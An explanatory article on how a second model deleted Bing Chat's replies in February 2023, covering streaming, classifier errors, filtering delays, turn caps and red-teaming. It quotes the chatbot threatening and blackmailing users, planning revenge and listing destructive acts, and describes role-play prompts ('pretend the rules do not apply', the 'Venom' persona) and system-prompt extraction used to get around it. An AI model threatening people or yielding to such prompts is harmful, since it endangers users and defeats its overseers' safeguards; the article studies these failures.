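# The output filter that deleted Bing Chat's replies as users read them

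## Bing Chat in February 2023 and how a reply could vanish

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft built into its search engine, Bing, and its web browser, Edge. It launched on 7 February 2023, ran on a language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and used web searches to help answer questions. Within days, users noticed that after the chatbot had written several sentences, the whole reply could disappear and a short stock apology would replace it. According to Microsoft's explanation in Semafor's *Microsoft’s new AI didn’t want to talk about the Holocaust* (2023), a second AI model checked everything the chatbot wrote and deleted these replies. Removing text that a user has already seen is called a *retraction*, and the fixed apology that replaces it is a *canned message*.

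### Who had access, and what went into a reply

Microsoft (2023) opened the product as a limited preview on desktop computers. Anyone could try some sample queries on the site, but full access meant joining a waitlist. After a week, Microsoft reported in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that it was testing with people in more than 169 countries. After a month, it reported in another post, *The New Bing and Edge*, that the preview had more than a million users. Microsoft dropped the waitlist on 4 May. The February accounts of vanishing replies therefore come from early adopters, including journalists and researchers who were deliberately probing the system, and are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would have seen a reply vanish.

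At launch Microsoft described the underlying model only as a next-generation one, more powerful than ChatGPT. It later named the model as GPT-4 in Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on the product's safety measures that it last updated in April. The same document lists what the model received each time a user sent a message:

- the user's message;
- the recent conversation, meaning the earlier turns of the same chat (a *turn* is one user message and the reply to it);
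- the *metaprompt*, Microsoft's word for hidden instructions that guide the model's behaviour, for example to answer in the user's language of choice;
- text from the top web search results.

Microsoft wrote only the metaprompt. The rest of the model's input came from the user, the open web and the chatbot's own earlier replies, so the company could not know in advance what the model would be responding to. The metaprompt did not stay hidden for long. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got the chatbot to print what appeared to be its list of rules, as he recounted in TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*. The list included the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, which users soon applied to the emotional persona it showed in long conversations.

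### Streaming

A language model produces text a small piece at a time, and a long answer can take a while. A product can wait for the whole answer before displaying it, or it can display the pieces as the model writes them, which is called *streaming*. OpenAI's service sends developers the whole output at once by default, but they can switch on streaming so that their programs can start displaying an output before the model has finished it.

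Bing Chat streamed its replies, sending the text in chunks. In a post for software developers, Microsoft (2024) explained that waiting for full responses was impractical. The engineers could not make the model finish sooner, but they could make the product feel close to instant by streaming. The post dates from January 2024, almost a year after the launch, and calls the product Microsoft Copilot, the name Bing Chat had taken by then, so it is good evidence of why the product streamed but weaker evidence of how the February 2023 version worked inside.

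The server usually sent the entire reply so far with each update, rather than just the newest words, and the page redrew the message each time. The engineers gave three reasons: this was simple to build, a later update made up for one that got lost, and the text on the screen was an edited version of the model's output anyway. Between the model and the user, Microsoft's software added and reordered citation links, fixed formatting, and checked for offensive and harmful content. If the product already worked this way in early 2023, the server could retract a reply without any special mechanism, by sending one more update for the same message with an apology as its entire text. The engineers do not describe a retraction, so this is an inference from their design, though a fairly safe one.

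### A retraction as the user saw it

On 16 February 2023 Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording of his chat with Bing, captioned "Watch as Sydney/Bing threatens me then deletes its message" (Lazar, 2023). In the reply that appears on the screen, as transcribed by TIME, the chatbot tells Lazar "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and that it can expose and ruin him. The message then disappears. According to The Register's *Microsoft's new AI BingBot berates users and lies* (2023), it is replaced by "I am sorry, I don't know how to discuss this topic" and a suggestion to learn more on bing.com.

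The canned message did not show that it had replaced another reply or why that reply was removed. A user who looked away at the wrong moment would have seen only a bland refusal. Bing Chat's threat to Lazar is public because he was recording his screen.

A retraction could also cut a reply short. Semafor's reporter asked "What was the Holocaust?" and watched the answer vanish while the chatbot was still giving it. The product still did this after it was renamed Copilot. 404 Media described it explaining a slang word, stopping mid-sentence, deleting everything and proposing a different topic. In an Associated Press story carried by the Arizona Daily Star, the chatbot produced a toxic answer, erased it "within seconds" and moved on to a fun fact about a breakfast cereal mascot. The *detection delay* is the time between the display of a violation and its removal, or the amount of text displayed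 in between.

### Refusals, blocks, retractions and ended chats

Not every missing answer was a retraction, and February's reports often run together several things that work differently.

Sometimes the model generated a refusal itself, just as it generated any other reply. It did this when its training or the metaprompt steered it away from a subject, and the refusal tended to fit the question. In The Business Standard's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’*, a reporter wrote that when she asked whether she could call the chatbot Sydney, it answered that it had "nothing to tell you about Sydney".

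A block happens before any text appears. Software flags the user's message or a reply that is still on the server, and the user sees only a fixed notice. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to other developers through Azure OpenAI, where a flagged user message returns an error and no reply, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. A retraction happens after the text has appeared, so the user may have read it.

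The chatbot could also end the chat. Its reply to the reporter who asked about Sydney included "This conversation is over. Goodbye." In another case, retold by Futurism, a reporter clicked on a question Bing had suggested, which asked how it felt about being a search engine. The chatbot said it preferred not to continue, and her next message produced only blank responses. After a retraction, by contrast, the conversation stayed open. Semafor's reporter then asked the chatbot why it had deleted its answer, and it replied at some length.

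A refusal by the model and a block by the filter can look the same on screen. Before getting the Holocaust answer that vanished, Semafor's reporter had asked the same question in another browser window and received the reply "I don't know how to discuss the topic". That is almost word for word the canned message in Lazar's recording, which suggests a fixed notice rather than a sentence the model composed, although a model can produce stock phrases too. Asking the chatbot does not help much either. It told the reporter that it had thought the answer might be too upsetting, but if a separate model did the deleting, as Microsoft said, the chatbot was most likely making up a motive for something it had not done.

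### What a classifier does, and how it errs

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts items into labelled groups. An *output classifier* is a separate model that labels the chatbot's text as allowed or not allowed. Other software acts on that label, and the classifier itself does not write or revise the reply.

The classifier can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is harmless text that it flags. The Holocaust answer looks like one, because the user asked a plain historical question and the reporter described nothing in the reply worth suppressing. A *false negative* is harmful text that the classifier lets through. When von Hagen asked the chatbot for its opinion of him, it called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and added that it did not want to harm him or be harmed by him. TIME quotes parts of the message and mentions no deletion. Whether this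 counts as a miss depends on what Microsoft had set the classifier to detect, since a veiled threat that ends with a smiley face may have fallen outside its categories.

Reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Microsoft's later filters for Azure customers, for example, grade text in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and the customer chooses the level at which filtering starts. A customer who filters everything from "low" upwards will catch more harmful text, but also lose more harmless text, than one who filters only "high".

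The maker of a streaming product must also decide when the classifier checks the text. Under *buffered filtering*, the server holds back each chunk until the classifier has passed it, so every chunk arrives a little late. Under *asynchronous filtering*, the server sends text to the screen immediately and the classifier checks it afterwards, which avoids the delay but lets some harmful text through. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes both options for Azure customers. With the asynchronous option, the flag arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and Microsoft advises developers to remove what they have already displayed. Amazon's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same choice for its cloud service.

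To users, Bing Chat behaved like a product with asynchronous filtering. But Azure's asynchronous filtering option arrived only with a 2024 version of Microsoft's developer interface, so its figures may not apply to Bing Chat in February 2023.

### The cap on long chats

Most users that month noticed a limit on the length of conversations rather than the retraction of replies. The limit drew complaints, and it dealt with a different problem.

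Bing Chat launched with no limit on chats, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Microsoft published a post about the first week on the evening of 15 February, hours before the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published his account of an unsettling conversation with the chatbot. The post was mostly positive and reported that 71 percent of the ratings on AI-powered answers were a thumbs up. But the company conceded that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft explained that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

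Both causes make sense because the model based each reply partly on the recent conversation. A hostile or confessional exchange became input for its next message, and that message became input for the one after. Microsoft later called the result "conversational drift".

Microsoft thought the problem was rare because it took "a lot of prompting". But a spokesman said that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, according to The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, so up to a tenth were longer. If "messages" includes the chatbot's replies, a 15-message chat holds only seven or eight questions. The share of conversations that reached 15 questions must then have been smaller, but Microsoft did not give it.

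Microsoft capped Bing Chat at 5 turns per session and 50 per day two days after the first-week post, on 17 February by the date in OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). The company announced the cap in another post in its series *The new Bing & Edge*, saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input.

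The limit was a third of the chat length at which Microsoft had found problems, and Microsoft began raising it within days. OnMSFT (2023) reported the first increase on 21 February, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reproduced a statement promising more. Huculak (2023) reported the March increases in *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported the one in June.

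| Date in 2023 | Limit per session | Limit per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 February (launch) | none | none |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 27 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

By mid-March, users could again hold chats as long as those Microsoft had warned about, and by June they could hold chats twice as long. Microsoft said in February that it was improving the model as it raised the limits.

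The cap limited what went into the model regardless of content, so a chat about train times ended at the fifth turn just as a quarrel did. The classifier checked the model's output and could flag a reply at any point in a conversation. Microsoft listed the two as separate measures in its April document. The Holocaust answer vanished a week before there was any cap, in a newly opened window and on a question the reporter had just asked, so drift did not cause the deletion and no limit on chat length would have prevented it.

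## What Microsoft has said about the second model

Microsoft gave its most direct account of the deletions to a reporter three days after the launch. Its later publications are either vaguer or about a different product.

### The explanation to Semafor

When Semafor's reporter asked about the deleted Holocaust answer, the chatbot apologised and wrote that it had been "trying to be respectful and informative". The reporter told it to speak more freely, and they moved on to Holocaust denial, which it at first refused to discuss but then did. It also suggested that it would remember the reporter's preference for an open conversation.

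Microsoft said in the same article of 10 February 2023 that the second model had deleted the responses about the Holocaust and about Holocaust denial.

There is good reason to believe Microsoft's version over the chatbot's. The chatbot could not have learned from any input on Microsoft's list that another model had flagged its reply. It was also wrong about itself elsewhere in the conversation. Microsoft told Semafor that the chatbot would start fresh in the next window, despite what it had promised. The reporter still described moderation with "a computerized version of emotional intelligence". That mistake is easy to make when one model deletes an answer and another apologises for it in the same chat window.

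If a separate model deleted the replies, the apparent success of asking the chatbot to speak freely is harder to explain, because the request was addressed to the chatbot. The request could have affected the classifier by changing what the chatbot wrote next, or directly if the classifier also read the user's messages. It may also have made no difference. The chatbot worded its answers differently each time, so a reply close to the classifier's threshold could be deleted on one attempt and remain on the next. The reporter's first question had already produced different outcomes in two browser windows.

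Microsoft also told Semafor that this moderation was more advanced than ChatGPT's at the time. The article gives no figures to support that, and "more advanced" could refer to the classifier's accuracy, the subjects it covered, or its checking of replies while the chatbot was still writing them. The filter deleted an answer to a plain question about the Holocaust, which is some evidence against its accuracy.

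### The responsible-AI document of April 2023

Two months later, in its document on the new Bing's safety measures, Microsoft said that it ran classifiers on search queries, users' chat messages, and the system's replies. Microsoft already used some of these classifiers in ordinary Bing search and had added others for chat. The "second AI" in Semafor's article was therefore probably several models, or at least one of several.

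The document gives examples of the content that worried Microsoft:

- self-harm and violence
- graphic content
- intellectual property
- inaccurate information
- hateful speech
- text that could relate to illegal activities

Microsoft presents the classifiers and the metaprompt as two ways of reducing all of these problems, without saying which problems each one handles, so the list is not a list of the classifiers' labels. A classifier can recognise a violent sentence from the sentence alone, but it would usually need to check an inaccurate one against something else.

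The examples do not include the hostility, sulking and declarations of love that made Sydney famous. Microsoft dealt with the chatbot's tone separately, through the limit on turns. A reply could be alarming and still fit none of the listed categories, although an explicit threat might count as violence.

Microsoft wrote that when a classifier flagged something, the possible consequences included not returning the generated content to the user, diverting the user to a different topic, and redirecting the user to traditional search. The list does not mention deleting text that the user could already see. Microsoft introduced the list with "such as", so it may be incomplete. Still, someone who knew the product only from this document would conclude that flagged replies never reached the screen, although Microsoft had told Semafor in February that some did.

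The canned messages do fit the other two responses. The one in Lazar's recording redirected him to search at bing.com. The one in 404 Media's *Microsoft's AI will delete its own answer before your eyes* began "Hmm…let's try a different topic". Microsoft most likely described the message the user saw at the end and left out the reply that had been on the screen a few seconds earlier. When Microsoft updated the document in February 2024, it kept the same three responses (Microsoft, 2024).

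Microsoft also says that, to help users understand the product, the chat offered clickable questions, including "Why won't Bing respond on some topics?" This encouraged users to ask the chatbot the kind of question it had answered unreliably for Semafor's reporter.

### How Microsoft tested for harm

Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering for new foundational technologies at Microsoft, gave the fullest description of the work behind these safeguards in a talk at the launch event on 7 February. Microsoft did not stream the event live but posted a 55-minute recording afterwards, according to Neowin's *You can now watch Microsoft's Bing and Edge chatbot AI press event*. Microsoft's *Reinventing search with a new AI-powered Bing and Edge* also links to video of the event.

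Bird's team needed to test far more conversations than people could hold and read. Its idea was to use OpenAI's new model to test the product built on it. Her example was planning an attack on a school. Early *red teaming*, in which experts deliberately try to make a system misbehave, had shown that the new model could give much more sophisticated instructions than earlier ones. But a model that understood attack planning well enough to help with it could also recognise it. Bird's talk and the April document together give the procedure:

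1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to a particular kind of harm.
2. The model played a hostile user and followed the templates through thousands of conversations with Bing.
3. The team took the guidelines that expert linguists use to label text and rewrote them as instructions that the model could follow.
4. The model and human experts labelled conversations separately, and the team revised the instructions until there was "significant agreement" between them.
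5. The model then labelled conversations automatically. The team used the results to find gaps, change the safeguards and run the test again.

Windows Central's *Microsoft AI Event LIVE Blog* (2023), written by a reporter in the room, records the same main points: a simulator that acted as an adversary, a labelling scheme made with linguists, and a "tight loop of testing, analyzing, and improving". Asked about objectionable content in chats, three days before Semafor's article, Bird answered that Microsoft had "an AI system that goes around the model". That is a fair short description of a set of classifiers on the model's input and output.

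Bird did not say that the labelling model in these tests was also the model that deleted Bing Chat's replies. The labelling model read simulated conversations so that engineers could count failures. Deleting replies meant judging a real reply within seconds, often before it was complete.

Neither Bird nor the April document gives a number for "significant agreement". The closest thing to one is in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023), which Bird co-wrote later that year. The paper describes the same kind of testing system, in which GPT-4 both simulates the user and labels the conversations. Experts choose the severity level, for example 7 out of 10, at which a conversation counts as a defect. The *defect rate* is the proportion of conversations that count as defects.

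To check GPT-4's labelling, the team compared its scores with human scores on 266 answers. Both rated *groundedness*, or how well an answer followed from the source text, from 1 to 5. The scores were identical in 60 percent of cases, within one point in 80.5 percent and within two points in 93.6 percent. Two raters picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would match in 20 percent of cases, be within one point in 52 percent and be within two points in 76 percent. GPT-4 therefore did clearly better than chance, but the 93.6 percent figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The paper has no such figures for violence or hate, so the result is only a rough guide to what Bird's team may have accepted as agreement.

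The paper also reports that GPT-4 sometimes gave the same conversation different labels on different runs, so the researchers had it repeat the labelling, for instance five or seven times, and took the majority result. This is practical for finished conversations but would probably take too long for a filter on a live chat, where the user is waiting. GPT-4 also sometimes justified a score by citing things that were not in the conversation.

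Magooda and colleagues also warn that a defect rate of zero means only that the system passed the tests in the current set. The rates are useful for comparing two systems, or one system before and after a change, but they do not measure the chance of harm in real use.

Their method treats the system under test as a black box that takes an input and returns an output. If Microsoft tested Bing in the same way, and the simulated user received only the final text of each reply, then a threat that stayed on the screen for ten seconds before an apology replaced it would have counted as a success. It is unknown whether Microsoft's simulator also recorded the earlier text.

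### What the team had not expected

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, answered users' questions on Twitter in the weeks after the launch. His short, informal replies contain more information about the gaps in the preparation than the company's official posts do.

Parakhin wrote that the team had concentrated on accuracy, responsible-AI issues and security, and that the trouble with Sydney was "a genuine surprise". He said versions of Sydney had been running for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". That was not quite right. Willison (2023) linked to a Microsoft support forum thread from 23 November 2022 in which a user in India complained about a rude new chat mode in Bing. The chatbot had told the user, "I do not care or respect your feedback".

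According to Parakhin, the first version of Sydney ran on an older model, Turing-Megatron, while the launch version ran on the best model OpenAI had produced by then. The year of trials had therefore partly tested a different model, and having little trouble with the older model was weak evidence about the new one.

Parakhin also described the attack that the team had missed. A user wrote very rude or strange statements for several turns, and the model lost track of who had said what and began to predict the user's next line instead of replying. He wrote that the team had only recently discovered drift in long conversations, because most people used the chat for one to three turns.

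When someone on Twitter suggested an AI chat that "breaks itself", Parakhin replied that this was exactly how Microsoft did it, but that the simulated attacker was "not as creative as users" and "very nice by default". This is a weakness in the procedure Bird described, because the failures a simulator finds depend on its templates and its own tendencies, and a polite model is unlikely to produce a twenty-turn quarrel. Critics of Bird's approach argued more broadly that a filter built this way catches only the harms its makers anticipated.

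Parakhin also said that longer sessions would require another call to a model, to detect when the user had changed the subject. The extra call would take up computing capacity and lengthen the waitlist. Each check by the output filter also used capacity, though he was not talking about the filter. Checking a growing reply ten times uses more than checking it once, so in February 2023, with a waitlist to clear, Microsoft had a reason to check less often than it might have liked.

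### Azure's filter and the Holocaust answer

Microsoft has published much more about the filters it sells to other companies through its cloud service, Azure, than about Bing's. In October 2023 it launched Azure AI Content Safety, a set of models that detect harmful text and images, as a separate product. According to Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, the company had relied on the technology for its own products, and Bird said it had been essential to releasing chat in Bing responsibly. So Bing and Azure shared at least some filtering technology by that autumn, but Bing may have used different models, settings or timing in February.

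Even so, Azure's definitions suggest that the filter could have deleted the Holocaust reply because it rated the reply as medium severity. Microsoft later published examples for each severity level. The medium level includes historical references to genocide and the Holocaust "without endorsement or glorification" under violence, and texts that deny the Holocaust under hate. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Azure by default filters everything rated medium or higher, in both users' messages and replies.

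A filter with those definitions and that threshold could delete a sober answer to "What was the Holocaust?" while working as intended. The mistake would then be in the policy, and a more accurate classifier would not correct it. But the definitions are inconsistent, because they also rate violence-related terms as safe in historical or educational contexts. A neutral answer about the Holocaust could therefore be kept or deleted. Bing was similarly inconsistent with Semafor's reporter.

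The medium level for violence also includes bullying and intimidation, which would cover the threats in Lazar's recording.

### Buffered and asynchronous filtering

By default, Azure uses buffered filtering for streamed replies. The service collects the reply in chunks and runs the classifiers on each one. If a chunk passes, the service sends it on. If it fails, the user never sees it, and the developer's program receives an error.

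The delay depends on the chunk size, which Microsoft does not give. If, for example, a model writes 80 characters a second and the service waits for 400 characters before checking them, the user waits five seconds, plus the time the check takes, before any text appears. Smaller chunks would shorten the wait, but a classifier that checks only a few words at a time may miss a meaning that is clear only from a whole paragraph.

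In November 2023, nine months after Bing's users began seeing replies vanish, Microsoft announced asynchronous filtering as an option for Azure customers. In *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, Zarfati (2023) wrote that users might receive some harmful passages that the default setting would have stopped. At first, customers had to apply and be approved to use the option, for purposes that included search, question answering and chat, all of which Bing Chat did.

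The stream stops when the flag arrives, which Microsoft's documentation guarantees will happen within a window of about 1,000 characters. The service cannot take back text it has already sent, so only the developer's program can remove that text from the screen.

The same page includes records of two real replies. In the first, a user asks what colour is. The model's text goes out immediately, with no safety labels. A separate message then marks about the first 150 characters as safe, and a final message covers the whole reply, including the text already marked safe. A filter that works like this can judge a sentence in light of what follows it, which would explain how a reply could run for several sentences and then disappear entirely.

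In the second record, the user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The model begins to supply them, and the service eventually flags characters 65 to 1,056, counted from the start of the user's message, as protected material. Microsoft says such labels apply only to text the service has already sent, so the service had sent about 990 characters of the song, almost the whole permitted window.

Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over a model's output. It warns that this promise may not cover protected material, such as lyrics, that the filter flags only after it has appeared on screen, even if the text is then removed.

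If Azure's buffered filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered and the developer gets an error message, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Whether Bing did the same is not public, but if it did, heavy server load could have let through replies that the classifier would normally have caught.

### What a reader could see within 1,000 characters

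How much of an offending passage could someone read before it vanished? The answer depends on how fast the text appears and how fast the person reads. Assume that:

- an English word takes up six characters, including the space after it;
- the model produces text in pieces, called tokens, of four characters each;
- the model writes 20 tokens, or 80 characters, a second;
- the user reads 240 words a minute, which is four words, or 24 characters, a second.

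On these assumptions 1,000 characters come to about 167 words. They take 12.5 seconds to appear and about 42 seconds to read.

If the offending text starts with the first word of the reply and the flag arrives at the end of the window, the user has 12.5 seconds to read it, which is enough for 50 words.

If the offending passage is further down, the user may not reach it before the reply disappears, because the text appears more than three times as fast as the user reads. Suppose the passage begins *p* characters into the reply. A user who reads in order from the top reaches it after *p*/24 seconds, and the program removes the reply after at most (*p* + 1,000)/80 seconds. These times are equal when *p* is about 430, or roughly 70 words. If the passage begins later than that, the reply is removed before the user gets to it.

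The speed of the model matters a great deal here:

| Streaming speed | Time for 1,000 characters to appear | Words read if the offending text comes first | Furthest starting point the user reaches in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens a second | 25 seconds | 100 | 1,500 characters |
| 20 tokens a second | 12.5 seconds | 50 | 430 characters |
| 50 tokens a second | 5 seconds | 20 | 140 characters |

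When the window is a fixed number of characters, a faster model leaves users less time to read the text before the filter deletes it. These estimates assume the worst case for when a flag arrives, since 1,000 characters is the limit of Azure's guarantee and many flags may come sooner. But they underestimate how much users can see, because people do not always read in order. Someone who watches the newest line as it appears will catch part of a passage wherever it begins, and a screen recording captures all of it.

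If a short reply ends 300 characters after the offending sentence, all of it can be on the screen before Azure's guarantee requires any warning.

These figures illustrate how asynchronous filtering works, but they don't measure Bing's filter in 2023, for which Microsoft has published no window. The Associated Press saw an answer vanish "within seconds", which is consistent with every row of the table.

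### What Microsoft has not disclosed

Microsoft has not identified the model that checked Bing's replies. It may have been a large language model like the GPT-4 labeller in the tests, or a smaller and faster classifier of the kind that Azure uses. A smaller classifier could check replies more often but would probably be worse at interpreting context. Microsoft also has not disclosed whether the model received each reply alone or with the preceding conversation. A sentence such as "I know where you live" can be a threat or a line from a story that the user asked for, and the model would need the earlier messages to distinguish the two.

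The thresholds are unknown too. Azure's default starts at medium severity, but Microsoft may have set a stricter threshold for Bing, a consumer product under intense press attention. Microsoft wrote in the April document that it was changing the product daily, so it may also have changed the settings during February, and two users who saw different results a week apart may have been subject to different settings.

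The only evidence of how often the server checked a reply is indirect, from recordings and users' descriptions. The server could have checked after every update, after a set number of characters, or only once the model had finished. Some answers vanished mid-sentence, so it can't have checked only finished replies.

Microsoft has also published no error rates for the filter, although it had at least some of the data. The April document describes a metric for how well Bing as a whole avoided harmful content, calculated from the labelled conversations, and a procedure for updating the measurements whenever the product or its safeguards changed. Microsoft did not publish the metric's value. The metric counted only harmful replies that got through, so it would not have shown how often the filter removed harmless ones, like the Holocaust answer.

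## Conversations recorded while replies disappeared

Microsoft confirmed that a second model deleted replies but never explained what kinds of text that model removed. The closest evidence comes from people who saw replies vanish in mid-February 2023 and published accounts of it. Three of these accounts are detailed enough to examine: those of Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist; Ben Thompson, who writes a newsletter about the technology business; and Seth Lazar, a philosopher who filmed a threat disappearing.

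Their accounts resemble medical case reports, in which a doctor describes a single patient at length. A case report can prove that something happens, but not how often, because nobody has counted the patients to whom it did not happen. These conversations were also atypical. Roose wrote that he had pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone", and Thompson was trying to reproduce hostile exchanges that other people had posted. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the vast majority of conversations were shorter and more focused than his.

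### Roose's transcript of 14 February

Roose talked to the chatbot for about two hours on the night of Valentine's Day. He told The Ringer in a podcast interview the following week that he had seen screenshots of strange conversations and wanted to test the limits of what it would say. The Times printed the whole conversation, about 10,000 words, leaving out only some annotations that linked to websites. Roose also wrote a column about it, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), but the transcript is the better source because it has three deleted messages and the column mentions only one.

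Roose sent 61 messages, and the replies to the 21st, 25th and 39th disappeared. At each of these points, the transcript has a short summary of what he saw, in square brackets, followed by the canned message.

Before the first removal, Roose had brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of their personality that people hide and repress. He asked what destructive act might appeal to the chatbot's shadow self. It wrote a list that included hacking into computers and spreading propaganda and misinformation. The list vanished, and Roose saw "I am sorry, I don't know how to discuss this topic", followed by "You can try learning more about it on bing.com."

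Roose asked to see the answer the chatbot had "deleted before finishing", so the text must have vanished while the chatbot was still writing it. The chatbot refused twice. He then asked again as a pure hypothetical, stressing that he was not suggesting anyone do these things. This time the chatbot listed six items, which stayed on the screen. They included hacking into websites, spreading propaganda or malware, scamming people through fake accounts, and manipulating users into doing "things that are illegal, immoral, or dangerous". This list included everything Roose named in his summary of the deleted one.

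The deleted list may have contained something worse that Roose's summary leaves out. The second reply began by repeating his disclaimers, which might have led a classifier to rate it as milder. The lists may also both have been close to the threshold, with small differences in wording putting only the deleted one over it.

Disclaimers did not prevent every deletion, though. Roose next asked, still hypothetically, about the shadow self's "ultimate fantasy", something darker and more extreme. The chatbot wrote about manufacturing a deadly virus, making people argue until they killed each other, and stealing nuclear codes. That reply disappeared too, and this time the canned message was "Sorry, I don't have enough knowledge to talk about this", followed by "You can learn more on bing.com."

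The third removal came 14 messages later, after a quarrel, a reconciliation and some questions about Microsoft's staff. The chatbot had claimed that without its rules it could hack into and control any system on the internet, and that reply stayed. Roose asked how. The chatbot began to explain that it would use its skill with language to persuade bank employees to give up customers' information and nuclear plant employees to hand over access codes. The explanation disappeared partway through, and "My apologies, I don't know how to discuss this topic" appeared in its place, followed by "You can try bing.com for more information."

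None of the remaining 22 replies disappeared. In the fifth, the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with Roose, and nearly every later reply came back to its love for him. Roose told it that he was married and getting uncomfortable, and tried to change the subject to films and programming languages. It answered that he and his spouse did not love each other and that their Valentine's Day dinner had been boring.

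The three canned messages are the only replies in the transcript without an emoji; each of the other 58 contains at least one. The chatbot's own apologies also differ in wording, using "I'm sorry" and never "I am sorry". The chatbot would be unlikely to omit emojis from exactly these three replies, so the style supports Microsoft's statement that something other than the chatbot was responsible.

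### Thompson's lost answer and his screen recording

Thompson's account appeared in his newsletter, Stratechery, within two days of 14 February, since Roose's column quotes it. He had been pasting in prompts from other people's strange conversations without success until he asked about Marvin von Hagen, the student who had posted the chatbot's rules.

At first the answers were mild. The chatbot called von Hagen friendly and intelligent and wrote that it would not seek revenge if he harmed it. Thompson's fifth question was how it would retaliate if it had no rules, and it replied that it had no desire or ability to retaliate. Next, he told it to pretend that it was Sydney and that the rules did not apply, and to describe its revenge. It wrote several paragraphs about ways to take revenge on von Hagen. The text disappeared before Thompson could take a screenshot, and he was left with "I am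 sorry, I don't know how to discuss this topic" and "You can learn more on bing.com."

Microsoft blamed sessions of 15 or more questions for the chatbot's worst behaviour, but this exchange had only six. Microsoft's later five-turn cap would have ended it before the sixth question. Thompson could still have opened a new topic and started with that question, although the answer might have been different.

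Thompson asked for the erased answer three times, once telling the chatbot it was a helpful assistant doing a good job, but it refused each time. In a new session he tried sympathy instead, and got it to imagine an AI that was its opposite in every way, which it named Venom. He asked how Venom would punish Kevin Liu, another student who had exposed the name Sydney. The chatbot suggested that Venom might insult Liu, hack him back, or spread false and embarrassing claims about him. Thompson has screenshots of these replies and mentions no deletion. Like the lost answer, they concern revenge on a real person, but they are vague, and the chatbot disapproved of the ideas as it listed them.

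At one point Bing Chat replayed a conversation between Sydney and Venom, with a smiling emoji after each of Sydney's sentences and a devil after each of Venom's. The text vanished after about 50 lines. Thompson was recording his screen by then, but his article describes the dialogue without quoting it.

Those 50 lines are the only measure in these accounts of how much text a user saw before a removal. If each line was a short sentence of 60 characters, the total was about 3,000 characters, three times the window that Microsoft later guaranteed to Azure customers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the detection delay starts at the offending passage, which could have come anywhere in the 50 lines.

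In the last exchange Thompson describes, he had referred to Sydney as a girl and refused to apologise. The chatbot told him he was not a good person and not worth its time and energy. It added that it would block him from Bing Chat and report him to its developers. He has a screenshot of that message as well.

### Lazar's video and other witnesses

Lazar posted his video of the threat being deleted on 16 February, the day Roose's column came out. The canned message, as quoted by The Register, matches the one from Roose's first removal word for word, so Bing showed the same apology after deleting a threat against the user as after deleting a list of hypothetical misdeeds.

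The five canned messages in these accounts contain three different apologies and three referrals to bing.com, in four combinations. Thompson's message combines the apology from the first removal in Roose's conversation with the referral from the second. The wording therefore seems to have been chosen from a small set of phrases, with no visible connection to what the filter had found.

Lazar also shared an exchange on Twitter (sethlazar, 2023) in which, according to his caption, the chatbot threatened to kill him for exposing its plans to Roose. Unlike the caption to the video, this one does not mention a deletion. That is weak evidence that the threat was not deleted, since the caption may simply have omitted it.

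A reporter for Tom's Hardware, writing after Roose's column appeared, also found that provocative replies sometimes disappeared before they were complete. When he asked the chatbot who had harmed it, it began to answer about Liu and von Hagen. That text vanished before he could capture it, but the chatbot named both men when he asked again. He then asked what it would like to do to Liu. He recalled that it started to write something like "I'll make him regret it" before that text disappeared too. On the next attempt, it wrote that it would do nothing to either man but that both should apologise.

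When the same reporter asked the chatbot how it would harm its enemies, it gave him suicide prevention resources, as if he had talked about harming himself. This may have been a different safeguard. He does not describe any earlier text disappearing, so the resources could have come from a block on his question or been the model's own reply.

According to Dazed, one user told the chatbot that Gertrude von Splonk was the king of Spain. The chatbot responded angrily to the lie, froze for a while and then deleted its previous message.

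### The messages to von Hagen

Thompson's lost answer was about von Hagen, who also received some of the most hostile messages of the month. No published account of those messages mentions any being removed.

He had asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. It answered that the rules mattered more. It added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", and made a further exception for requests for harmful content. It ended by warning that it would report him to the authorities if he hacked it again. Willison (2023) reproduced the full reply in *Bing*.

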